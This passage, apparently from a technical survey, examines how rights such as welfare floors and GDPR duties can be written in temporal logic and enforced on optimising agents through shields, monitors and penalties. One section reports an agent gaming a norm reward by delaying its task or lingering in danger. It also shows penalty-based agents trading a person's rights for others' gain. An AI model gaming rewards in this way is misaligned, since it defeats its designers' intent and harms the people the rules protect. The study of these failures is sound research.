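The privacy act has four propositions, which give 16 combinations. The six bad ones are those in which the company collects personal information, medical information or both without a court order. Forbidding all six is equivalent to Alechina and colleagues' formula for full compliance. If parliament added consent as a ground for collection, the drafter would add one proposition and one rule and run the algorithm again.

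The number of combinations doubles with each new proposition, so thirty propositions give more than a billion. The theorem prover must run separately on each combination, but only once, before the system starts.

Neufeld and colleagues describe the safety fragment of LTL as the formulas without U. That description would include `F remedy`, which is not a safety property under the definition based on bad prefixes. The mistake does not affect the algorithm's output, which uses only G and X and expresses safety properties.

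The method evaluates each state separately, so it cannot measure how long something has lasted. To include the two-month floor, a designer would have to add a proposition such as `thirdmonthC`, meaning "this is at least C's third month in a row below the floor", and update it with a counter.

Norms about actions cause a more serious difficulty. A driver at a red light has a duty to stop, but the state records only that the light is red, so the first version of the algorithm treats merely being at a red light as a violation. It also misses the prohibition on drinking while driving, because the state of driving is not bad in itself. A second version describes each action by the states before and after it, which works only if no other action produces the same change. Suppose a welfare office may not cut C's support, and the designer describes a cut as "supported this month, not supported next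 month". C's own decision to leave the scheme also fits that description, so the formula would forbid the office to let her leave.

### When someone has already fallen below the floor

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that comes into force because someone has violated another duty. A well-known example is called the gentle murder: you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. Compensation for falling below a welfare floor has the same structure. Consider an office with three rules about household C:

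1. Keep C above the floor.
2. If C falls below the floor, compensate her.
3. If C does not fall below the floor, do not compensate her.

For simplicity, suppose that compensation is due in the same month and does not itself lift C above the floor. The compliance specifications are `G ¬belowC`, `G(belowC → compC)` and `G(¬belowC → ¬compC)`. Joined with "and", they are equivalent to

```
G(¬belowC ∧ ¬compC)
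```

The duty to compensate has no effect, because the first rule excludes every trace on which C falls below the floor, and the second rule applies only to those traces. Neufeld and colleagues prove more generally that when all norms must be met, adding a contrary-to-duty obligation to its primary obligation does not change the specification.

As with a missed deadline, a single month below the floor makes this formula permanently false, whether the office then compensates C or ignores her. The specification therefore stops giving guidance just when C needs the second rule.

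Another option is to require only weak compliance, which accepts a violation if the office carries out the duty that follows from it. This creates the opposite problem, because the first rule now has no effect and the other two are equivalent to `G(belowC ↔ compC)`. An office that leaves C below the floor every month and compensates her each time satisfies this formula, and so does an office that never lets her fall below it. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the primary obligation has no effect whenever no other norm depends on it and the compensation duty has no compensation duty of its own.

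Whether weak compliance is acceptable depends on what compensation means. In Governatori's act, the law excuses a company that destroys the data unread, so weak compliance is a reasonable standard. Neufeld and colleagues reject it for the gentle murder, because a duty to kill gently does not make killing permissible. For a welfare floor, weak compliance amounts to protection by a liability rule, under which the office may leave C in poverty as long as it pays compensation.

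LTL can still describe each grade separately, as Alechina and colleagues did for the privacy act. One formula would describe the traces on which C never falls and receives no compensation, another those on which she falls and always receives it, and a third all the rest. But a person has to rank the three, because nothing in the formulas makes the first better than the second.

### Separate penalties

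One way to include the ranking is to give each violation its own penalty. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, by Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, does this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

Their method reverses an earlier one, the restraining bolt, which gave a program extra reward for satisfying temporal formulas. Such rewards are risky when norms are conditional. `G(q → p)` holds for as long as *q* has not occurred, so the program collects the extra reward at every step where the norm requires nothing of it, and it can gain by delaying its task. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show this in a small game where a merchant earns points by gathering and selling resources, and a norm forbids taking wood from trees. With a typical discount on future rewards, the extra reward must be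 more than about 103 points per step to make obeying the norm worthwhile. But above about 60 points, the merchant does better by staying in a dangerous area to collect the reward for longer, so no value makes obedience worthwhile without also rewarding delay.

They therefore use violation specifications, which are the negations of compliance specifications. For `G(q → p)` this is `F(q ∧ ¬p)`, "at some point *q* holds and *p* does not". The program loses points when it satisfies this formula and gains nothing when the norm does not apply. The check then starts again, so a second violation loses as many points as the first. Otherwise a program that had violated a norm once could keep violating it without further penalty. They encode an exception as a second formula whose reward cancels the penalty when the exception applies. These specifications can also mention actions directly, instead of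 describing them by the states before and after.

Suppose our office loses 10 points for each month below the floor, another 20 for failing to compensate C for it, and 5 for unnecessary compensation. The table shows the results of applying the two formulas and the penalties to each kind of month.

| What happens in the month | Compatible with all three rules? | Compatible with weak compliance? | Penalty |
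|---|---|---|---|
| C above the floor, no compensation | yes | yes | 0 |
| C above the floor, compensation | no | no | 5 |
| C below the floor, compensation | no | yes | 10 |
| C below the floor, no compensation | no | no | 30 |

Only the penalties distinguish all four cases. They also still guide the office after a violation it could not have prevented. If a drought pushes C below the floor, the office can still avoid losing the other 20 points.

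The drawback is that the floor is no longer guaranteed. Suppose leaving C below the floor for a month frees money that raises other people's welfare by 40 points, and compensating her would use up 15 of those points. The program loses 10 points for leaving her below the floor and another 20 if it doesn't compensate her. It therefore scores 40 − 15 − 10 = 15 points if it compensates her, 40 − 10 − 20 = 10 if it doesn't, and 0 if it keeps her above the floor. A program that maximises points will let C fall and then compensate her. It would keep her above the floor only if the gain to others were less than 25 points. If compensation used up more than 20 points, it would never compensate her.

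The penalties thus determine how much welfare for everyone else outweighs a violation of C's rights, a trade-off that a floor was supposed to prevent. A penalty larger than any possible gain would restore the floor's priority, but the designer would need to know the largest possible gain. Neufeld and colleagues set their penalties by trial and error. In one of their games, the penalty is 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over goods when attacked there. They propose calculating the smallest sufficient penalties in future work.

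A designer could also combine the two approaches. If the office always has enough money to compensate C, a shield could enforce `G(belowC → compC)` as a hard rule, while penalties discourage the office from letting her fall below the floor. C would then be guaranteed compensation but could still fall below the floor.

### Obligations derived from the agent's own utilities

Some deontic logics can state both a duty and its violation without using penalties or producing a contradiction. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses a logic with an operator for "the agent ought to see to it that". An agent ought to see to it that φ if every strategy that maximises its expected utility guarantees φ. To check whether an agent has this obligation, a program computes the agent's best strategy, removes every other choice from the model, and tests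 φ on what is left. φ may include a probability, as in "with probability at least 0.75, the drone never flies over the playground".

Under this definition, the allocator in the household example *ought* to see to it that C receives nothing, because it can maximise total welfare only by never supporting C. More generally, a maximiser in this logic has a duty to respect a right only if its utilities already make doing so optimal. The definition still helps a designer see what an objective implies before anyone uses the system.

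Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that a design team sets certain non-negotiable obligations for the agent, whatever its utilities. If the agent's best strategy fails to meet one, an algorithm changes the strategy but not the rewards. In their example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital by the fastest route, which passes a playground. The algorithm moves the drone's strategy away from that route until it avoids the playground with the required probability. By the paper's definition, however, the altered drone still does not have the obligation, because its utilities are unchanged and taking the fastest route is still optimal. The designers have imposed the requirement from outside, as a shield would.

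The logic handles contrary-to-duty obligations better than a single LTL formula does. "The cabinet ought to be full" and "the cabinet is not full" can both be true, so the rule "if it ought to be full and is not, the agent ought to order more" can apply. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check such rules by placing the agent in the state that follows a violation and computing its obligations from there. But those obligations also come from the agent's utilities. After C falls below the floor, the office ought to compensate her only if every optimal strategy from that point includes compensation, so it has no such duty if the money would do more good elsewhere.

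*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses one reward for the agent's task and a second, "deontic" reward for the norms. The agent maximises the task reward, but only among strategies that maximise the deontic reward. A welfare office organised this way would treat the floor as a side constraint, looking for the most total welfare among the policies that respect it.

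Nobody has to write down the deontic reward, and Makarova and Abbas doubt that doing so is always possible. Earlier results show that some LTL requirements have no equivalent reward that depends only on the current state, and Makarova and Abbas suspect the same is true of their own probabilistic logic. A reward based on whole histories might work, but deciding which histories deserve a high reward would require a logical statement of the norm. As they acknowledge, this circularity seems to make the deontic utility unnecessary, which conflicts with the logic's premise that obligations come from utilities. For rights that should bind a maximiser, the circularity suggests starting with the norm and treating any utility function as a way of implementing it.

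Their algorithm starts with a strategy that satisfies the norm and improves it one state at a time, allowing only actions that appear to keep the norm's probability high enough. They claim that the final strategy still satisfies the norm and that no permitted change at a single state would improve it, although a better strategy may exist. The proof that every step preserves the norm appears to have a gap, because the algorithm judges a new action by probabilities calculated for the old strategy. Suppose the norm is that C eventually gets a hearing. Her caseworker can either hold the hearing or refer the file to another desk, which always sends it back. Referral passes the test because, under the old strategy, the caseworker would hold the hearing once the file came back. If referral also earns more reward, the algorithm adopts it, and C never gets a hearing because the file keeps moving between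 the two desks.

### Data-protection rights

The most developed translation of real legal rights concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law. In *Enforcing the GDPR*, Hublet, Basin and Krstić wrote a core set of its provisions in metric first-order temporal logic, which adds numerical time limits to first-order temporal logic. They built a program that enforces these provisions in web applications and tested it on a microblog, a conference manager and a health-record manager.

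The specification has the form "always, none of the following violations is occurring". For the right to erasure, the violation is roughly:

```
there are a person and an item of her data such that
    the application collected the item from her,
    she asked for its erasure at least i days ago, and
    the application has not erased it since
```

Here the designer chooses the number *i*, which is at most 30. The GDPR requires a response "without undue delay", so the translation replaces a vague standard with a deadline. The translation refers only to the past and present, which makes the rule a safety property. The enforcer can block some events, such as the use of data, and cause others, such as its erasure.

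| Right | GDPR clauses | What the enforcer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Use only with consent or on another legal ground | 5(1)(b), 6(1), 7(1), 7(3), 9(1), 9(2) | block the use |
| Access and portability | 15(1), 20(1) | grant access |
| Rectification | 5(1)(d), 16 | correct the data |
| Erasure | 17(1), 17(2) | erase the data and notify others who received it |
| Restriction of processing | 18(1) | block the use |
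| Objection | 21(1) | block the use |

The list omits the principle that organisations should collect no more data than necessary, and their duties to tell people how their data is used. It also omits Article 22, which restricts decisions made solely by automated means. For people whose benefits depend on a program, that article may matter more than any on the list.

Even the clauses on the list lose some of their exceptions. Article 17(3) lets an organisation keep data that it needs for a legal claim, and Article 21(1) lets some processing continue despite an objection if the organisation shows compelling grounds. The formulas for erasure and objection omit these exceptions, so they are stricter than the law. The formula for legal grounds is more lenient than the law. It lets an application use data without consent if the application has claimed a legal ground, and the enforcer records the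 claim without checking whether it is valid, so an application that makes false claims would still satisfy the formula.

Before this work, Arfelt, Basin and Debois analysed which parts of the regulation a program can monitor in *Monitoring the GDPR*. They formalised those parts and ran a monitor on industry logs, where it detected violations. This is good evidence that such formulas can find breaches in real records, although it does not show that the formulas capture everything the law requires.

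*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) sets out four requirements for a good translation. A program must be able to enforce the formulas, the system must report the relevant events and carry out the enforcer's commands, the formulas must be faithful to the law, and both lawyers and engineers must be able to understand them. A tool can check only the first requirement automatically, and legal experts must judge whether the formulas are faithful. The most comprehensive earlier translation, DAPRECO, contains more than 900 formulas, but legal experts had validated only a small portion of them. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić found inaccuracies when they converted some of its provisions into enforceable formulas. Their preliminary case study did not involve legal experts, so the corrected formulas still need expert validation.

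Data-protection rights are easier to enforce than a welfare floor, because an organisation can usually erase one person's data, or stop using it, without reducing what anyone else receives.

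## What a shield can be proved to enforce

The enforcer for data-protection rights could block some events and cause others. Enforcing a welfare floor depends on causing events, because blocking an office's actions does not get anyone paid.

### Monitors that halt, edit or only observe

The theory of enforcement comes from computer security, where a monitor watches a program and stops it before it breaks a rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised exactly which rules such monitors can enforce. The slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* give the central theorem, from 2000, that these monitors enforce only safety properties.

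The monitor can use only the history so far. If a trace violates the rule, the monitor has to halt it after some finite history, and it will then also halt every other trace that begins with that history. If one of those traces obeyed the rule, the monitor would halt it wrongly. So every violating trace must have a bad prefix, which is a finite history that no trace obeying the rule begins with.

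However, halting the system is enough to enforce a safety property only when that property expresses a negative right. `G ¬belowC` is a safety property, but a monitor that halts the welfare office just before C falls below the floor leaves her with no support at all.

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that can also insert actions into a program's output and suppress them. Such a monitor can enforce some liveness properties if it may hold actions back indefinitely. Suppose every cut in C's support must eventually be followed by a replacement payment. The monitor queues the cut until the payment order is ready, then releases both together. If the order never comes, the monitor never releases the cut. This method covers every rule that an infinite trace satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do, which is the form of the recurrence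 properties in the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy.

The method assumes that events can be held back while the monitor waits. An office can hold a letter in a queue, but it cannot delay a drought or a month's rent. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore distinguish events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for enforcing a rule when some events are beyond the monitor's control.

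The passage of time is the most important event that no monitor can prevent. The right to a remedy within *k* months, `G(harmC → F≤k remedyC)`, is a safety property, but a monitor that can only block acts cannot enforce it. The right is violated when the deadline passes without a remedy, and blocking acts cannot stop time from passing. Enforcing a deadline requires the power to bring about the remedy. In the household example, the shield has this power as long as the money arrives, because it can replace the list of households that the office supports.

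### How to compute a safety shield

For a safety property and a finite model of the world, an algorithm can find every decision that a shield may safely allow:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that detects bad prefixes. For a k-step floor this is the counter of consecutive months below the floor, with one copy for each household.
2. Combine the automaton with the model of the world. Each state of the combination records the counters and anything else that matters, such as this month's budget. Its transitions show where each decision can lead, given each event that the environment might produce.
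3. Start with all the states in which nobody has broken the formula. Remove every state in which each available decision could lead out of the set. Repeat until a round removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those decisions that stay inside the set whatever the environment does.

The remaining states form the winning region. The environment can force a violation within one step from any state removed in the first round, within two steps from any state removed in the second, and so on. Every remaining state has some decision that always leads to another remaining state. If the algorithm removes the starting state, the specification is not realisable and no shield exists.

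The resulting shield is also the most permissive, meaning it allows every decision that any correct shield would allow there. A stricter shield might protect people just as well, but it would restrict the optimiser needlessly. The running time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions, and the number of states is often enormous.

### The household example solved

If the office in the household example can support *c* of *n* households each month, it can keep a k-step floor for everyone exactly when

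```
n ≤ c(k + 1)
```

If the floor holds, every household receives support at least once in any *k* + 1 consecutive months. Those months have only *c*(*k* + 1) places, so *n* cannot exceed *c*(*k* + 1). Conversely, if *n* is at most *c*(*k* + 1), the office can divide the households into *k* + 1 groups of at most *c* and support the groups in turn, so that each household waits at most *k* months.

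A shield also has to know which states are safe once the optimiser has departed from this rotation. A household that has just spent *i* months below the floor needs support within the next *k* + 1 − *i* months. Call it "due within *j* months" if that number is at most *j*. A state is winning exactly when, for every *j* from 1 to *k* + 1,

```
at most c·j households are due within j months
```

The condition is necessary because *j* months contain only *c*·*j* places. To show sufficiency, suppose the office always supports the *c* households due soonest. At most *c* are due this month, so no household's floor is breached this month.

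The condition still holds next month. For any *j* up to *k*, the households that will then be due within *j* months are those now due within *j* + 1 months that receive nothing this month. Before the office chooses, at most *c*(*j* + 1) households are due within *j* + 1 months. If there are more than *c*, all *c* places go to them, which leaves at most *c*·*j*. If there are *c* or fewer, they all receive support and none are left. For *j* = *k* + 1, the condition is just *n* ≤ *c*(*k* + 1), which stays the same every month. The office can therefore continue this way forever.

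Now let six households, A to F, share two places a month. The table gives the number of combinations of counter values, including some that no schedule would produce.

| Floor | Is 6 ≤ 2(*k* + 1)? | Safe combinations of counters | Winning states |
|---|---|---|---|
| one month (*k* = 1) | no | 64 | 0 |
| two months (*k* = 2) | yes, exactly | 729 | 378 |
| three months (*k* = 3) | yes, with room to spare | 4,096 | 3,188 |

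With *k* = 1, the algorithm's first round removes the states in which three or more households are due this month, and 22 states remain. From each of those, the office can support two households, but the other four will then all be due next month, so the second round removes all 22.

With *k* = 2, the first round removes 233 states for the same reason. The second round removes another 118, in which five or more households are due within two months. The third round would remove states in which seven or more households are due within three months, but there are none, so the algorithm stops.

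The office can now keep its promise, but the optimiser has almost no influence. In the first month it may choose any of the 15 pairs. In the second month it must choose two of the four households not yet supported, which gives it six options, and in the third month it must support the remaining two. From then on, the shield allows exactly one pair every month.

With *k* = 3, every four months contain eight places. Each of the six households needs one, so the optimiser can assign the other two freely. Suppose A, B and C gain as much from support as before (10, 9 and 4 units) and D, E and F each gain as much as C. Without a floor, the households' total gain is 19 units a month. Under the two-month floor, it averages about 11.7. Under the three-month floor, it can average 13.75 if the optimiser repeats the four pairs AB, AC, AD and EF.

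An optimiser that takes the best allowed pair each month without planning ahead gains slightly less. It settles into AB, AB, CD, EF, for an average of 13.5. The shield protects the floor equally well in both cases, because its guarantee does not depend on how good the optimiser is.

### The number of states

With twenty households and a three-month floor, there are (*k* + 1)ⁿ = 4²⁰ safe combinations of counters, or about 10¹², far too many to list in an ordinary table.

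The proof above suggests a much smaller representation, because whether a state is winning depends only on how many households have each counter value, not on which households they are. Twenty interchangeable households can be distributed over the four values in only 1,771 ways. The optimiser's choices may still depend on who receives support, because the households need to be interchangeable only for the shield. If ten of the households had a one-month limit and the other ten a three-month limit, the shield would count the two groups separately and need 3,146 combinations.

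In this example, the shield can count the households due within *j* months, for *j* = 1, 2 and so on, and compare each count with *c*·*j*, so it does not need a table of states. But the formula depends on the example's simple rules. If support sometimes lasted two months, or if some households could be reached only in certain months, the designer would have to prove a new condition or return to the general algorithm.

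### Specifications with numbers

The counters record only whether a household is below the floor, but a shield that sets the amount of each payment has to work with numerical values. If the algorithm treats every comparison as an independent proposition, it might plan for an impossible income that is at least 100 but not at least 50.

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for safety formulas that contain arithmetic. The method replaces each comparison with a proposition, then adds a formula that excludes impossible combinations and describes which combinations the system can still choose after each possible input. It relies on a proof that the translated specification is realisable exactly when the original is, so an ordinary algorithm can solve the translation. The shield converts the answer back into numbers while it runs.

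Suppose C earns *x* in a month and the office adds a payment *y*, with the rules `G(x + y ≥ 100)` and `G(y ≤ 40)`. If the model allows C's earnings to fall to 50, the winning region is empty, because no permitted payment is large enough. If earnings never fall below 60, a shield exists. When C earns 70 and the program proposes a payment of 20, the shield must replace it with a payment between 30 and 40. Rodríguez and colleagues show how to choose among the safe corrections with an objective function, which here might select the payment closest to the proposal.

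### Shields that cannot see everything

A welfare office rarely knows the full state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues build shields for this situation. The shield keeps a list of all the states consistent with the decisions and observations so far. It allows a decision only if every list that could result is still winning. Updating the list requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are.

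Suppose the three-month floor applies and C has been below it for two months. The office sends a payment but won't learn until next month whether it arrived. In the meantime, her counter is either 0 or 3. If it is 3, she must receive support now. Because the office does not yet know which it is, the shield reserves a place for her in both cases, even though that place could have gone to someone else if the payment arrived. This guarantees the floor only if the model excludes two failed payments in a row.

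Incomplete knowledge also makes the computation harder. The number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of states, and Carr and colleagues note that finding a winning strategy is EXPTIME-complete, which means that no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case. (They add that practical methods exist.)

Carr and colleagues prove that a shield for avoiding bad states remains correct if its model includes every real transition, even if it also includes some that never happen. Their guarantee for reaching a goal requires the exact set of transitions. A welfare floor is a matter of avoiding bad states, so including a kind of payment failure that never happens only makes the shield too cautious. But a right to a remedy requires reaching a goal, and the shield's plan for delivering the remedy could depend on a transition that never happens.

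### Why liveness properties resist shielding

Suppose C has suffered a harm and the office can either remedy it this month or wait. The right is `G(harmC → F remedyC)`, with no deadline. As long as a remedy remains possible, every state is winning, so a shield that only keeps the office inside the winning region never intervenes.

If a right requires only that a remedy eventually come, an optimiser may wait forever. Suppose the remedy costs 10 units and the optimiser discounts future costs by 1 per cent a month. Waiting one month reduces the cost from 10 to 9.9 in today's terms. The same comparison holds every month, so the optimiser keeps waiting. No finite history violates the right, because the remedy could still come, but the infinite trace does.

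*Follow the STARs* gives two reasons why liveness is hard for shields: a finite history does not settle whether a liveness property holds, and liveness does not easily allow permissive strategies. A short proof shows the difficulty with permissiveness. For each number *m*, a shield can let the office wait *m* months and then force the remedy. Every one of these shields enforces the right. A most permissive shield would have to allow whatever any of them allows. Since waiting through any given month is allowed by a shield with a large enough *m*, the most permissive shield would allow waiting in every month and would not enforce the right.

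Safety properties do not have this problem, because a shield can judge each decision separately. If every decision stays in the winning region, the whole sequence satisfies the safety property.

### Ways to enforce an eventual remedy

Setting a deadline avoids the problem by fixing *m*. `G(harmC → F≤m remedyC)` is a safety property and has a most permissive shield whenever it is realisable. But someone has to choose *m*, and any choice forbids longer delays that the original right allows.

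If nobody can choose a number, a designer might rely on the program's own behaviour. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield is sufficient for goals the system should eventually reach, provided the program is fair. A program is fair if it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. A program that acts partly at random is fair if every allowed action always has a positive probability. An optimiser that always waits is not fair. The proof gives no upper limit on the waiting time.

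A liveness-preserving shield is designed to preserve any liveness property that the program would have satisfied without it. An ordinary safety shield can destroy such a property. Suppose a safety rule lets an office support person A or person B in response to an application, but not both, and a faulty program always approves both. The shield has to remove one approval, and the rule allows it to remove A's every time. If it does, A never receives support, although the program alone would have supported her infinitely often.

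A liveness-preserving shield must also ensure that the corrected decisions satisfy the listed liveness properties whenever the program's own decisions do. In this example, it would have to return to A again and again. But if the program itself never approved A, the shield could let her wait forever.

*Follow the STARs* goes further and enforces the liveness property itself. Its shields can handle every ω-regular property. They use a strategy template, which puts three kinds of condition on decisions:

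- The system never takes an **unsafe** action.
- It takes a **co-live** action only finitely many times.
- If it keeps returning to the states where a **live group** of actions is available, it keeps taking some action from that group.

C's remedy forms a live group. The template permits any finite delay and excludes only an endless one. It can do this because its conditions apply to whole traces, whereas a list of allowed decisions applies to one state at a time.

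The shield enforces a template while the system runs by changing the probabilities with which the program chooses its actions. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For live groups, a counter goes up by one each time the system passes through a state with a live group without taking one of the group's actions, and returns to zero when the system takes one. The shield multiplies the counter by an enforcement parameter γ, adds the result to the probability of the live actions, and rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ and rescales again. For co-live actions, a similar counter reduces the probability with every use.

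Suppose the program would remedy C's harm with probability 0.2 each month and wait with probability 0.8, and let θ be 0.1. The table shows the probability of a remedy this month, after the office has waited for the stated time.

| Months already waited | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 70 | 1 | 1 |

The two parameters therefore imply a deadline. With only these two actions, waiting becomes impossible after at most (1/θ − 1)/γ visits, however strongly the program prefers to wait. With θ = 0.1, that is 9 visits for γ = 1 and 90 for γ = 0.1. The counter records visits to the decision, not time, so if the office looks at C's file only once a year, 9 visits take nine years.

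*Follow the STARs* proves that traces starting in the winning region satisfy the specification, either in every case or with probability one, depending on how the designer computes the template. The proof requires the model's complete graph of states and possible transitions, but not the transition probabilities, the rewards or the inner workings of the program. The shield can also accept new requirements while it runs, as long as the system can still meet all the requirements together from its current state.

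The paper also proves that the shield can be made to interfere very little. For any fixed length, some setting of γ and θ leaves every history of that length that could still end well almost as probable as it was without the shield. This is good for the optimiser's reward but may be bad for C. If the unshielded program would almost certainly make her wait ten years, a designer can choose a setting that guarantees her right to an eventual remedy but still almost certainly makes her wait ten years.

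A further theorem guarantees a minimum frequency of visits to the required states, but for a model with *N* states the guarantee is at most one visit every *N* steps. In a model with monthly steps and 4,096 states, that is one visit every 341 years. Actual visits could be far more frequent, but proving that a claimant will get timely help requires a deadline in the specification.

### Floors that the office cannot keep

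If a floor is not realisable, the algorithm detects this before the office promises it. The designer can then raise *c*, lengthen *k* or protect fewer people. For the six households, a one-month floor needs three places a month. If the model allows the budget to fall to one place in any month, the office has to plan as if it had only one every month, and the shortest floor it can guarantee is five months.

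A floor may also become impossible to meet later because the model was wrong. Suppose the six households take turns under the two-month floor and one month's budget does not arrive. Each household then waits three months once, which breaks the floor for all six. With the same rotation under a three-month floor, everyone's floor would still hold. Spare places therefore also protect people against errors in the model.

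*k*-stabilising shields guarantee that the program regains control after a wrong decision. Such a shield overrides the program for at most *k* consecutive steps, then hands control back. This *k* is unrelated to the *k* in the floor. The shield keeps the specification true throughout, so it cannot enforce an unrealisable floor.

Even for a realisable floor, such a shield may not exist. Suppose a program follows the timetable AB, EF, CD under the two-month floor, and in the second month an error makes it propose AB again. The shield has no information about which pair was scheduled, and it supports C and D. It must then support E and F in the third month and, because there are no spare places, repeat AB, CD, EF forever. If the program keeps to its own timetable, the shield will overrule it in two months out of every three. Admissible shields are designed for cases where the override has no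 guaranteed end. They choose the correction that could end it soonest if the program cooperates.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, change the specification itself when the environment departs from the model. They use GR(1), a part of LTL whose specifications have the form "if these assumptions about the environment hold, the system guarantees these properties". The assumptions and guarantees can each include starting conditions, rules about single steps, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. An algorithm can construct a controller from a GR(1) specification in polynomial time, whereas full LTL can require time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

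Their shield keeps the system in the winning region, so the liveness goals remain achievable, but as Georgescu and colleagues point out, it does not enforce them. A separate component checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, the system pauses and a repair program does the following:

1. It weakens the assumptions until they are consistent with what has just happened.
2. It checks whether the system can still meet all its guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If so, it builds a new shield and stops.
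3. If not, it computes how the environment could defeat the system, and uses that strategy to find weaker guarantees that the system can meet.

Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water rises and stay off after methane appears, and the designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the guarantees contradict each other. The repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues also want high water always to clear eventually, which requires assuming that two-step periods without methane keep recurring. Otherwise, permanent methane could keep the pump off forever. The realisability check revealed this hidden assumption.

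The theorem shows that the repaired specification is realisable, that its assumptions fit the observed history, and that neither its assumptions nor its guarantees are stricter than before. It does not settle how the guarantee should be weakened, which is the most important question for a welfare floor. Suppose the budget for the six households falls permanently from two places to one. The office could extend everyone's limit from two months to five, or it could keep the two-month floor for A, B and C and drop D, E and F. Both changes are realisable and weaken the original guarantee, so the theorem would permit either. A repair modelled on the mine pump might instead suspend the floor whenever the budget is short, which is when people need it most. The designer should therefore decide in advance which weakenings are acceptable, for instance by requiring that every household keep the same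 limit.

### Learning to keep a floor by trial and error

All these methods start from a model of the world. A program could instead learn by trial which policies keep the floor, but Yang, Littman and Carbin proved a limit on this approach. Suppose a designer wants the learned policy to be, with high probability, almost as likely as the best one to satisfy an LTL formula. Without further information about the environment, the designer can calculate in advance how many trial steps this takes only if the formula's truth is always settled within a fixed number of steps.

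Neither `G ¬belowC` nor the k-step floor passes this test, because no finite record can confirm either. Suppose an office must choose between a payment system that never fails and one that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each month, where a failure leaves C below the floor. In a trial of 1,000 months, the unreliable system has about a 90 per cent chance of never failing, yet over an unlimited future it will break `G ¬belowC` with probability one. A longer trial would probably expose this system but could miss one with a lower failure rate, so no trial length is enough for every case.

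Over ten years the problem disappears. Choosing the unreliable system by mistake does little harm, because it has only about a 1.2 per cent chance of breaking the floor in that time. A system with a much higher failure rate would probably fail during the trial. An office that relies on learning can therefore have a finite-sample guarantee that C will not fall below the floor in the next ten years, but not that C will never do so.

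A shield for the unlimited floor avoids this limit because it requires no probability estimates. It does require a model of which events are possible, and records cannot establish that with certainty either. A thousand months without a failed payment do not prove that payments cannot fail. If the model excludes such failures, the designer needs some other justification, such as knowledge of how the payment system works or a reserve that pays automatically when the system fails.

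## Simulation experiments with shields and norm-following agents

A proof that a shield works applies only when its assumptions hold. Simulations can measure how often they hold, how much the shield reduces the decision maker's performance, and what happens when the shield's model is wrong. The experiments closest to welfare decisions test protections for groups of applicants. Others use robots in grid worlds, a simulated kitchen and a lunar lander.

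### Fairness shields over a fixed horizon

In *Fairness Shields*, applicants from two groups, a and b, arrive one at a time. A classifier recommends accepting or rejecting each applicant. The shield makes the final decision and incurs a penalty whenever it overrules the classifier. After *T* applicants, the bias between the groups must not exceed a fixed threshold. One measure of bias, demographic parity, is the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. Another, equal opportunity, is the same difference calculated only for applicants whose true label is positive, such as borrowers who would repay.

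The algorithm finds the cheapest shield that always meets the threshold by working backwards from the last applicant:

1. For each complete record of *T* applicants, set the remaining cost to zero if the bias is within the threshold and to infinity if it is not.
2. For each record that is one applicant shorter, consider every kind of applicant who might come next. Compare the cost of following the recommendation with the cost of overruling it, and keep the smaller.
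3. Average these costs, weighted by how likely each kind of applicant is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for shorter and shorter records until none are left.

Suppose *T* is 10, the threshold for demographic parity is 0.2, and nine people have applied. The office has accepted three of five applicants from group a and one of four from group b. If the last applicant is from group b, accepting her gives rates of 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2, which meets the threshold. If she is from group a, accepting her gives rates of 0.67 and 0.25, and rejecting her gives 0.5 and 0.25, so the gap exceeds the threshold either way. The remaining cost of this nine-person record is therefore infinite, and the shield makes its earlier decisions so that the record never occurs.

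Listing every record would take exponential time. If overruling has a constant cost, each applicant adds one of eight combinations of group, recommendation and final decision, so 100 applicants can produce 8¹⁰⁰ records, or about 10⁹⁰. But demographic parity depends on only four counters: the number of applicants and acceptances in each group. Records with the same counter values have the same remaining cost, so the algorithm computes it only once. For up to 100 applicants, there are only about 4.6 million combinations of counter values. With *p* counters, the running time grows at most like *T* to the power *p*, which is polynomial in *T*.

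The algorithm needs to know how likely each kind of applicant is, but an error in these probabilities only makes the shield less efficient than it could be. The fairness guarantee holds for every sequence of applicants.

The experiments used four standard datasets on income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with groups defined by race, gender or age. The classifiers were trained with five methods, four of them designed to reduce bias. The shields covered 100 applicants for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity, with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2. Without a shield, more than 40 per cent of runs broke the threshold for demographic parity and 65 per cent broke it for equal opportunity, while no run with a shield broke either. Computing a shield took about a second.

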